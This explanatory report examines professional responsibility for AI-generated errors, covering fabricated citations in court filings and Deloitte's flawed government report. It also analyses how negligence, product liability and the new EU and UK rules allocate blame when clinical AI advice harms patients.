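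The English High Court applied the rule to AI in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). A junior barrister cited five nonexistent cases in a claim for a man seeking temporary housing from a London council. One had the citation number of a real judgment about a charity's business rates. The barrister denied using AI, but later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. The first judge ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. He did not need to decide whether she had used AI, because she was responsible for a document with her name on it.

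The High Court heard a second case alongside it, an £89.4 million claim against a Qatari bank. The solicitor had relied on legal research that his client had done with AI. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that do not exist, including a decision attributed to the judge dealing with the application.

The court held that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else who has, must check the results against an authoritative source before advising a client or addressing a court. It referred the barrister and the solicitors responsible in both cases to their regulators, but did not start contempt proceedings. It also concluded that guidance alone was not working, because the profession already had plenty of it.

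### Citations and judgments

A judge can expose an invented case in minutes by searching a public database. The barrister's draft also stated that the law requires a council to house someone during a review, when the Act provides only that it "may". Anyone can find that error too, but only by reading the section. A judge cannot look up whether the claim was worth bringing. Competent lawyers could disagree, and one who turned out to be wrong could defend the advice as reasonable at the time. A disciplinary tribunal would probably need other lawyers' evidence to decide whether the advice was incompetent.

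Even among citation errors, courts tend to punish those that are easiest to prove. In April 2026 a New York magistrate judge fined a lawyer $2,500 for citing invented cases. He did not count real cases on the right topic whose holdings she had completely mischaracterised, although he called such citations "grossly misleading" (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*, 2026).

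Such errors are common. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% misrepresentations of real ones and 20% false quotations. The true share of misrepresentations is probably higher, because they are harder to catch. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the western United States set a stricter standard. According to the law firm Steptoe, the court held that a lawyer who has confirmed that the citations are real "must also read and reason".

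### American sanctions

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) was the first well-known American case in which a lawyer's brief cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the judge demanded copies of the decisions, the lawyer asked ChatGPT for them and filed what it produced. The court imposed a $5,000 penalty, and some later penalties have been much larger.

In December 2025 an Illinois court fined a law firm $50,000 and one of its partners $10,000. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* explains that the partner had used ChatGPT to draft part of a brief, knowing that other partners would review it. They did, but the lead lawyer didn't think the review included checking the cases. The firm's policy required meticulous checking of AI output, and the partner had published on the dangers of skipping it.

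Clients can suffer too. In February 2026 a New York federal judge entered judgment against a company because its lawyer kept citing invented cases, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). In one brief, 14 of the 60 cases cited did not exist. The lawyer had run it through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. In October the judge ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

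Sums this large are unusual. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, found a median of $3,000 among American cases in which lawyers had to pay. The largest was $110,204.38, in an Oregon case. The invented citations there had been deleted but the statements of law they supported remained, which the court called a cover-up.

### Whether sanctions have slowed the flow

Damien Charlotin, a French researcher, keeps the best-known count of court cases involving material invented by AI. The count had reached 2,334 worldwide when Robert (2026) interviewed him in November for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. An entry may therefore record only a warning, and the database can't include inventions that nobody noticed. In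 October, people representing themselves accounted for 885 of the 1,492 American entries and lawyers for 587.

Early sanctions did not stop lawyers. Vaquill AI's count of American entries involving them rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by mid-October 2026.

The worldwide quarterly count has since begun to fall, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth by 23 November, which would give about 200 for the full quarter at that pace. That estimate probably exaggerates the drop, because decisions reach the database late. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and Robert's article, so at least 33 of those must have been decisions from before October.

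Charlotin mainly credits better AI. An analysis reported in UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* supports this, although it did not cover legal citations. The share of cases with fines has also fallen, which suggests that deterrence is not the main cause. Langham (2026) counted 97 monetary sanctions in 524 American cases from 2025 (19%) and 58 in 668 cases from the first seven months of 2026 (9%). However, some of the 2026 cases may still end in fines, and a few heavily publicised penalties may have deterred lawyers more than the averages suggest.

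The number of British cases involving false or AI-hallucinated citations was still rising more than a year after *Ayinde*. A tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee listed 76 confirmed and suspected cases in early September (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) and 100 eight weeks later (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a November report in the Guardian that a senior crown prosecutor had cited a nonexistent case to the High Court, apparently taken from an AI answer to an internet search.

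Better models may make the signature rule harder to enforce. Calvert (2026) notes in *A Ceaseless Struggle* that by February a federal appeals court was already seeing the problem in the form of false quotations and false statements of law. A court clerk can't find these errors by searching for a case name.

### Expert witnesses

Expert witnesses sign their reports too, and judges depend on them for opinions that the judges can't form themselves. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a Minnesota case about deepfakes, an expert on AI and misinformation used AI to help draft his report, which cited academic articles that do not exist. In January 2025 the judge excluded his evidence. The false references destroyed the court's confidence in his care, even though they had no direct bearing on his opinion about deepfakes.

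In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York case about a family trust, an expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check his estimate of damages but could not recall what he had typed. The court put a similar question to Copilot on three computers and got three slightly different answers. Saving the prompt and output would have helped the expert explain the check, but a spreadsheet would have been a better way to do it.

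### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the system that automates penalties for people on welfare. CFO Dive reported that the contract was worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found errors in the final report, according to PQ Magazine's *AI errors ‘star’ in Deloitte report*.

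Letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) describe errors in the report. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists, and a journal article that nobody could find. It also gave another article the wrong title and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

The employment department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte later told the finance department that its staff had also used AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department complained that Deloitte had never told it this. It demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the original price, and Deloitte repaid it.

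In its apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Its chief risk officer directed a full check, and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a corrected version in October. That version needed further corrections in February 2026, according to the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

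Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. Rudge replied that nobody could trust recommendations built on a flawed method that the firm had not originally disclosed. Deloitte's position is plausible if the review rested mainly on tests of the computer code, because a false footnote would then do little damage. But if Deloitte could replace its legal sources without changing any conclusion, those sources had probably not informed the conclusions. A client can check the footnotes on its own, but it would have to repeat much of the work to check the recommendations.

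### Later cases and new contracts

Within months, a health workforce report that Deloitte's Canadian firm wrote for Newfoundland and Labrador turned out to cite fake studies under real researchers' names (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). Governments have made the same mistake without consultants. iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* reports that South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026 because at least six of its 67 sources were made up. The EU's cybersecurity agency published a report in which 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong.

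Clients have responded through their contracts. Australia's Department of Finance added clauses to its contract templates for consultants. If an agency consents to AI, the consultant may use only systems the agency has approved, must check their outputs and must keep detailed records. Newfoundland and Labrador now requires bidders to declare any intended use of AI and can audit it, according to CFJC Today's *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026). The Australian clauses are more useful than the Canadian rules after an error, because the client can demand the records and see who checked each output.

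### Professional rules compared

Law, accountancy and medicine hold professionals responsible for work they did not draft. The table uses English and American rules for law, the international ethics code for accountants, and the General Medical Council's standards for British doctors.

| | Law | Accountancy | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Provide a competent service | Keep up the knowledge and skill the work requires | Work within the limits of one's competence |
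| Checking | Check AI research against authoritative sources | Decide whether a technology's output is suitable for the purpose | Take reasonable steps to check that signed documents are accurate |
| Supervision | Solicitors answer for work that others do for them | Take reasonable steps to train and supervise staff | Delegate only to people with the necessary skills |
| Disclosure of AI use | Some courts and clients require it | No general duty, but explain a service's limits where appropriate | Depends on local law and the use |

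Lawyers have the most exact duty to check, probably because an opponent looks for their mistakes and a judge can punish them the same month. Doctors have no opponent looking for mistakes in their discharge summaries. Accountancy has the best rule on records. An auditor of company accounts must document the work well enough for an experienced auditor unconnected to the job to understand what was done and why. But that standard covers audits of accounts, so it may not apply to a consultancy study for a government.

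### Whether to require disclosure of AI use

Deloitte acknowledged that it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI. If it had told the department that AI was completing the citations, the department could have objected or checked the footnotes before paying. This is the best argument for disclosure, because clients usually can't tell from a finished text which parts came from AI and so don't know what to check most carefully.

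The argument against requiring signers to disclose AI use is that they already have to check everything, so disclosure adds no new duty. Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares AI to a typist or a junior associate in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* and doubts that lawyers need a new rule. One federal appeals court considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI and decided against it.

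Disclosure also fails if signers don't know they have used AI, as may have happened to the barrister in *Ayinde*. And once nearly everyone uses AI, a standard notice on every document won't help a reader find the weak claims.

Since 2025, California clinics have had to label AI-generated messages to patients about their health, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. The exemption is sensible if the review is careful, but experiments on reviewers give reason to doubt that it always will be. In court, disclosure seems most valuable after someone finds an error, because everyone then knows to recheck the rest of the document. Clients who commission studies have good reason to require disclosure from the start.

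### Tying each claim to a source someone has opened

A list of the document's claims, each tied to a source that a named person has opened, would be more informative than a notice about AI. For the housing claim in *Ayinde*, with an invented checker, part of it might have looked like this:

| Claim in the draft | What the source contains | Opened by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A council must provide housing during a review | Housing Act 1996, section 188(3): the council "may" do so | R. Shah, 9 January | Correct the claim |
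| The High Court confirmed this in *El Gendi* | The citation number leads to a case on business rates | R. Shah, 9 January | Delete |
| The council's refusal was irrational | No single source can settle this | – | Signer records the reasons and evidence |

Naming the checker prevents what happened at the Illinois firm, where several partners reviewed the brief and none opened the cases. The checker also has to read the original source. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk had caught fabricated quotations in a draft. He asked the AI to fix them and filed the result without reading it, and it contained seven false or misrepresented quotations. Software can reasonably do the first step, checking an official database for each citation.

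Checking a sample is not enough when errors are rare. Someone who checked ten random footnotes in the EU agency's report would have had about a 58% chance of finding nothing wrong. Checking only the footnotes also misses false claims that have none. KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents in 2026 after GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, found that only five of the report's 45 citations pointed correctly to their source. The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations* adds that the report contained false claims without footnotes, including one that described an airline's robot as a chatbot.

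Reading the 60 cases cited in a brief takes 15 hours at 15 minutes each, which may be more time than the AI saved. A lawyer can cut this time by citing only 20 cases and reading them properly.

The list has one serious gap because it doesn't include cases the AI left out. English solicitors must tell the court about relevant cases they know of, including unhelpful ones, so the checker should also search for authorities against each main claim. For a judgment such as "irrational", a later investigator can compare the signer's recorded reasons with the evidence the signer had at the time, though those reasons can't prove that the advice was right.

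## Who is legally responsible when AI advice causes harm

If a patient is harmed when a doctor uses an AI sepsis score, a court has to decide whether the doctor, the software developer or the hospital pays, mostly under rules that are older than the technology. The doctor sees the patient and makes the decision, but has no control over how the software works. The doctor also can't look up whether the score is right, the way a lawyer can check a citation by opening the case. The developer controls the software but never sees the patient. The hospital chose the software and set the alarm threshold, perhaps without testing either.

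### The responsibility gap and the nearest human

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person could foresee and control it. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict, so Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame either. He concluded that society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

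The argument fits today's clinical software only loosely. A sepsis model usually stays the same until someone retrains it. Nobody can predict its score for a particular patient, but the developer can predict roughly what share of cases it will miss. That is enough for many legal purposes, just as a car maker can be liable for bad brakes without knowing which car will crash.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human wrongly takes the blame, which protects the system and the people who built it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that height,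 stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes. A doctor who relied on a wrong score is just as exposed to blame, because the doctor's name is in the patient's notes and the family doesn't know the developer's engineers.

One reply to Matthias is that somebody can accept responsibility in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens argued in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) that a person of high enough standing could agree beforehand to answer for whatever a military robot did, even without having caused it. The law already has similar arrangements, such as making an employer pay for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer did nothing wrong.

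A hospital board could likewise accept responsibility for the sepsis cases its software misses. That would settle who compensates the family, though it wouldn't make the board culpable in the sense Matthias had in mind. It also works only if whoever accepts responsibility has the power to switch the software off. A junior safety officer given the job without that power would become another crumple zone, blamed for software they couldn't control.

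### A doctor who follows a wrong score

A low score helped persuade a doctor to send home the man with a fever. His family could sue the doctor and the hospital for negligence, and the developer under product liability law.

To win a negligence claim in either the United States or Germany, the family has to show that the doctor owed the man a duty of care and breached it, and that this caused his injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). Duty is easy to show because doctors owe one to their patients. Breach depends on what a reasonably careful doctor would have done in the same circumstances. If the man's blood pressure was falling, the low score is a poor defence, because a competent doctor would have acted on the blood pressure. If his signs were mild and the hospital had tested the software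 on its own patients, sending him home may have been reasonable even though it turned out badly.

A claim against a careless doctor can still fail if the family cannot prove causation. English courts generally require them to show that the breach more likely than not caused the harm. If antibiotics that evening would have prevented septic shock in 70% of such patients, the family can probably prove causation. If the figure is 40%, they would normally recover nothing in England, while courts in some American states would award part of the damages for the lost chance.

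The hospital may have to pay damages as the doctor's employer. It may also have been negligent itself, for example by copying another hospital's alarm threshold or never checking how many cases the software missed.

Product liability is often called strict because the family does not have to prove that the developer was careless, though American claims about a product's design or warnings are less strict and often depend on what was reasonable. The family still has to prove that the product was defective, and one wrong score doesn't prove that. If the developer accurately stated that the software catches 80% of sepsis cases, it will miss 20 of every 100 even when it works as described. The family needs evidence of a defect, such as results well below the advertised ones, an undisclosed weakness in older patients, or a design that fills in missing tests without telling the user. To find it,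 they will usually need the hospital's logs and the developer's internal test results.

The developer will probably answer that its software only gave advice and the doctor made the decision. American courts accept a similar argument about drugs. Under the "learned intermediary" rule, a manufacturer that adequately warns the doctor does not normally have to warn the patient. The developer's argument is much weaker if the doctor saw only a number and had no way to discover the fault.

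### A doctor who dismisses a correct alarm

In the invented audit record, the software correctly raised an alarm two days after a patient's bowel surgery, but the doctor dismissed it, and the patient got antibiotics nearly six hours later.

The legal test of negligence is the same, but the evidence looks worse for the doctor, because the family can show that a warning arrived and when the doctor closed it. The doctor's best defense is that fever and a fast pulse are common after surgery and that most sepsis alarms are false, as they were at all four health systems that tested Epic's second model. So dismissing an alarm is not careless in itself, though dismissing it without examining the patient might be. If courts treated every dismissed correct alarm as negligence, doctors would give antibiotics to everyone the software flagged.

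In a product claim, the family could argue that the display was defective even though the software gave the right answer. The screen did not show that a blood test was missing or that the software had assumed a normal result, and the family could say this omission led the doctor to take the alarm less seriously.

### How mock jurors judge the two mistakes

Courts have decided few such cases, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical ones. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and analysed responses from 1,356, having excluded the others mostly for failing comprehension checks. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose of 900 milligrams or an unusual dose of 4,500 milligrams,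 and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed her in every version, so the AI was right in the versions where the doctor rejected its advice and wrong in the others.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German adults and German doctors, because German judges rely heavily on court-appointed experts, while American juries weigh the evidence themselves.

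| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| High | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

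Comparing rows with the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's advice. In 2020, following the AI raised the rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose instead of the high one raised it by only 0.68. The mock jurors cared more about whether the doctor had agreed with the AI than about whether the treatment was standard. Legal scholars had predicted otherwise, expecting the law's preference for standard care to make doctors afraid of unusual AI advice.

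In 2023 the advantage of following the AI was 0.42 points among Americans, about a third of its earlier size. Opinions may have changed as AI became familiar, or the two samples may have differed. In every version, the German doctors were more lenient than any lay group. AI support seemed to matter most to them when the dose was unusual, but with only 248 doctors, that difference could be due to chance.

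These ratings measure how reasonable a decision seemed, not how a jury would vote, and participants neither heard expert witnesses nor deliberated with other jurors. Radiology experiments that asked for a verdict found a larger effect. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study led by Michael Bernstein in which participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a sign of disease in the chest. According to AZmed, which sells radiology AI, there were 1,334 participants, and those who read that the AI had found the bleed held the radiologist liable 72.9% of the time, compared with 50% for those who read that the AI had missed it too. AZmed's figures for a missed lung cancer were 78.7% and 63.5%.

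When participants also learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share who blamed the radiologist for the bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. A hospital that measures what share of its AI's alarms are false therefore has a figure that may help its doctors in court.

Whether the doctor first reads the scan without the AI also matters. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, which appeared in Nature Health in March 2026 according to Penn State, had 282 people judge a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. About 75% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. The mistake and its consequences were the same in both versions. Recording an independent first opinion may therefore protect doctors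 from lawsuits whether or not it makes them more accurate, and the evidence on accuracy is mixed.

### What doctors' organisations want

Doctors have noticed that they can be held liable whether they follow AI advice or reject it. The American Medical Association reported that clear liability rules ranked first in its 2026 survey among the regulatory actions that would build physicians' trust in AI. In 2023 the association wanted physicians' liability for AI limited and in line with existing law, according to HIT Consultant (2023), but it now wants new laws.

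The AMA published a liability framework on 29 October 2026 (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that it also targets contract clauses that protect vendors. Its main argument, as Vaidya summarises it, is that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against harm from clinical AI when they don't control much of its development and deployment.

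On 9 November, the AMA's House of Delegates adopted a policy to seek laws protecting physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The AMA's position is that the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable instead of the physician if a defective product harms a patient. Vesti.ru's *в США медики требуют защитить их от судебных исков за ошибки ИИ*, a Russian summary of an Axios report, adds that institutions would also be liable if they require staff to use the AI.

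Jesse Ehrenfeld, then the AMA's president, explained the reasoning behind this in 2024. Law360 reported his view that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to reduce the harm. He told TechNation that this would often be the developer, vendor or buyer rather than the end user.

Holding liable whoever is best placed to find an error is a good principle, but it doesn't always favour doctors. The developer is best placed to find a fault in how the system handles missing tests, and the hospital to find a badly chosen threshold, but only the doctor at the bedside can see that the patient is grey and confused. Broad legal protection for rejecting AI advice could cover a radiologist who ignored the AI's correct mark on an obvious bleed, and the patient would lose a claim that has nothing to do with a defective product. A legislature could avoid this by providing that rejecting AI advice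 is not negligent in itself, while leaving doctors liable for ignoring the rest of the evidence.

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the boards that license and discipline American doctors. Its 2024 report stressed physicians' accountability for AI, and Ehrenfeld objected to its principles. The AMA and the federation have since moved closer. On 12 November 2026 they released a joint report whose priorities include modernising oversight and addressing liability, according to *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (cfelixcpa, 2026). The federation has also set up a group to draft recommendations or model guidelines for the boards (FSMB, *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). The boards' views will matter even if the AMA gets the laws it wants, because a doctor protected from lawsuits could still lose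 a licence.

In Britain, Medical Protection, a non-profit that defends doctors against claims, has asked for reform in similar terms. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) quotes its fear that doctors will become a "liability sink". Both organisations represent doctors rather than patients, who have no choice about the software and may find that its maker is abroad or insolvent.

### Developers, hospitals, insurers and their contracts

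Developers generally want the professional to stay responsible. The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the US in June 2025, would protect AI developers from many civil claims when a doctor, lawyer or other professional uses their product. To qualify, they would have to publish the product's specifications and known limits. The bill is nearly the reverse of the AMA's policy. It would reward openness, but a published list of limits doesn't help a doctor who is too busy to read it.

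Hospitals complain that they can't afford the checks that would protect them. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued recommendations that leave most of these checks to each hospital. In Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026), the law professor Glenn Cohen says that not every hospital can pay for them, and that federal regulators never review the vast majority of medical AI. If courts come to expect every careful hospital to validate AI locally, small hospitals will be negligent more often because they are poor.

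Insurers dislike risks that can produce many claims at once. If 100 doctors each have a 1% chance of facing a claim in a year, an insurer can expect about one claim. If all 100 use the same software, a faulty update may lead to dozens of claims in the same month. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses from Verisk, an insurance data company, to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Malpractice insurance is separate, so a hospital would have to check both policies to know what is covered.

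Contracts can shift who pays for the harm, even after a court has divided the fault. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to reimburse the other's losses. Suppose a court awards a patient $2 million and finds the developer 50% responsible, the hospital 30% and the doctor 20%. The developer owes $1 million, the hospital $600,000 and the doctor $400,000. If the hospital had agreed to indemnify the developer against claims from clinical use, it may have to reimburse the developer's $1 million, which would raise its total to $1.6 million. If it also covers the doctor, it may have to pay the full $2 million.

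A liability cap has a similar effect. If the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees of $150,000, a hospital that has paid a patient $1 million for the developer's mistake can recover only $150,000. Neither clause reduces what the patient can claim, but both leave the developer with less reason to fix a fault. A fairer contract would make the developer pay for harm caused by defects and by known faults it did not disclose. The hospital would pay for harm caused by its own settings and by uses that the instructions rule out. Small hospitals may lack the bargaining power to negotiate these terms.

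### The new European rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so a family's rights may depend on when the hospital's version of the software came out.

The directive expressly counts software as a product, including AI and software that runs on a remote server. Companies that build AI into medical devices or patient apps count as manufacturers, as Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) points out. A hospital could also become a manufacturer if it substantially modified the software outside the developer's control.

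The family of the man with sepsis would still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. If they present a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the software broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. The directive largely solves the problem of opacity, because the developer now loses if nobody can explain the score and the other evidence points to a fault.

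In most countries, developers can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. The defence should rarely help a developer who skipped an ordinary test on older patients.

The directive also leaves out a good deal of AI advice. It covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial loss, so a company that loses money on a consultant's AI-drafted report has to rely on its contract or on negligence. Its preamble also states that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice had reached that view in *Krone* (2021), where it held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had harmfully advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. Diagnostic software clearly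 is a product. It is less clear whether a general chatbot that gives the same advice as the newspaper is one, and the courts will have to decide.

The AI Liability Directive, a companion law that the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people suing for negligence, including those suing hospitals. In some cases, it would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A family that blames the hospital for poor testing therefore depends on national law and has less help proving its case than it would against the developer.

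Few countries have liability rules specific to AI. A World Health Organization survey found that only four European countries had liability standards for AI errors and that legal uncertainty was the main barrier to adopting AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Ordinary negligence and product law still apply in the other countries, but there is no indication of how courts will apply them to AI.

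### British law

Britain is outside the new directive. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but Phillips reports that Medical Protection has complained that courts don't treat software as a "product" under the Act. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges and lawyers that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, consulted on AI liability in early 2026. In its draft, the taskforce took the view that the Act covers AI built into a physical product, such as a smart fridge, but essentially doesn't cover standalone AI. On that view, a sepsis model might be covered if it's inside a bedside monitor but not if it's in the hospital's record system.

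The draft also defended negligence as a flexible alternative. A judge can consider everyone in the chain and could blame both a hospital that deployed the software carelessly and a developer that exaggerated its accuracy. Phillips expected the final version in July. The taskforce's statements don't bind courts, though a High Court judge adopted its 2019 analysis of cryptoassets within weeks.

Phillips accepts the point about flexibility but thinks that flexibility makes the law less predictable, because there is no body of decided cases on medical AI. Doctors and hospitals don't yet know what standard they have to meet. Courts consider professional guidance when they decide what a reasonable doctor would have done, so the medical colleges could clarify part of the standard before any judge does. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, plans to review product liability.

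### Why people rarely win lawsuits over forecasts

Someone harmed by a bad public weather forecast usually has a much weaker legal claim than a patient. In November 1980, a storm far stronger than the National Weather Service had predicted caught lobster boats on Georges Bank, off New England, and several fishermen drowned. A wind sensor on a government buoy in the area was faulty. The families sued, and the trial judge found the government liable.

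The appeals court reversed that judgment in *Brown v. United States* (1986). Since 1946, the Federal Tort Claims Act has let people sue the American government for its employees' negligence, but not over discretionary functions, meaning decisions that involve a policy choice. The court held that this exception covered the forecasting and the buoy because an agency has to choose how much money and effort to put into its predictions. It reasoned that forecasts often fail, and that if even a few of the people harmed could find an expert to say the agency should have done better, the cost to the public would be "unlimited and intolerable".

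The protection has limits. In *Ingham v. Eastern Air Lines* (1967), another appeals court held the government liable because its staff had not told an airliner's crew that visibility at a New York airport had dropped. The exception did not apply because passing on a known measurement involved no policy choice. The Supreme Court added in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) that the exception also does not apply if a binding rule specified exactly what the employee had to do.

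Choosing to run an AI weather model, or to give it more weight than a physics-based one, looks like the kind of decision that *Brown* protects. Ignoring a mandatory rule requiring a person to approve AI-generated text before publication might not be protected, although the family would still face other obstacles, including a separate exception for misrepresentation. Private forecasters have no such immunity but have also done well in court. In *Brandt v. The Weather Channel* (1999), a federal judge dismissed a claim over a man who was lost at sea after relying on a television forecast, because the channel owed its viewers no duty to forecast correctly. A company whose AI model lies behind a public forecast would probably be even harder to sue successfully. English law often leads to the same result, since public bodies generally have no duty of care to protect the public from harm they did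 not cause.

Governments mostly respond to missed storms with inquiries. After the Great Storm of October 1987, which British forecasters had badly underestimated, the Met Office held an internal inquiry and two independent experts examined its findings. The changes that followed included more observations from the Atlantic, better computer models and better training for forecasters. Legislatures can also address what happens after a forecast is issued. After floods killed more than 130 people in Texas in July 2025, state lawmakers held hearings and passed laws on warning sirens and safety at summer camps.

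An inquiry can recommend a new buoy, which a court hearing a damages claim normally can't order, but the inquiry doesn't compensate the fishermen's families. A malpractice suit may compensate one family through a confidential settlement while every other hospital keeps using the same software.
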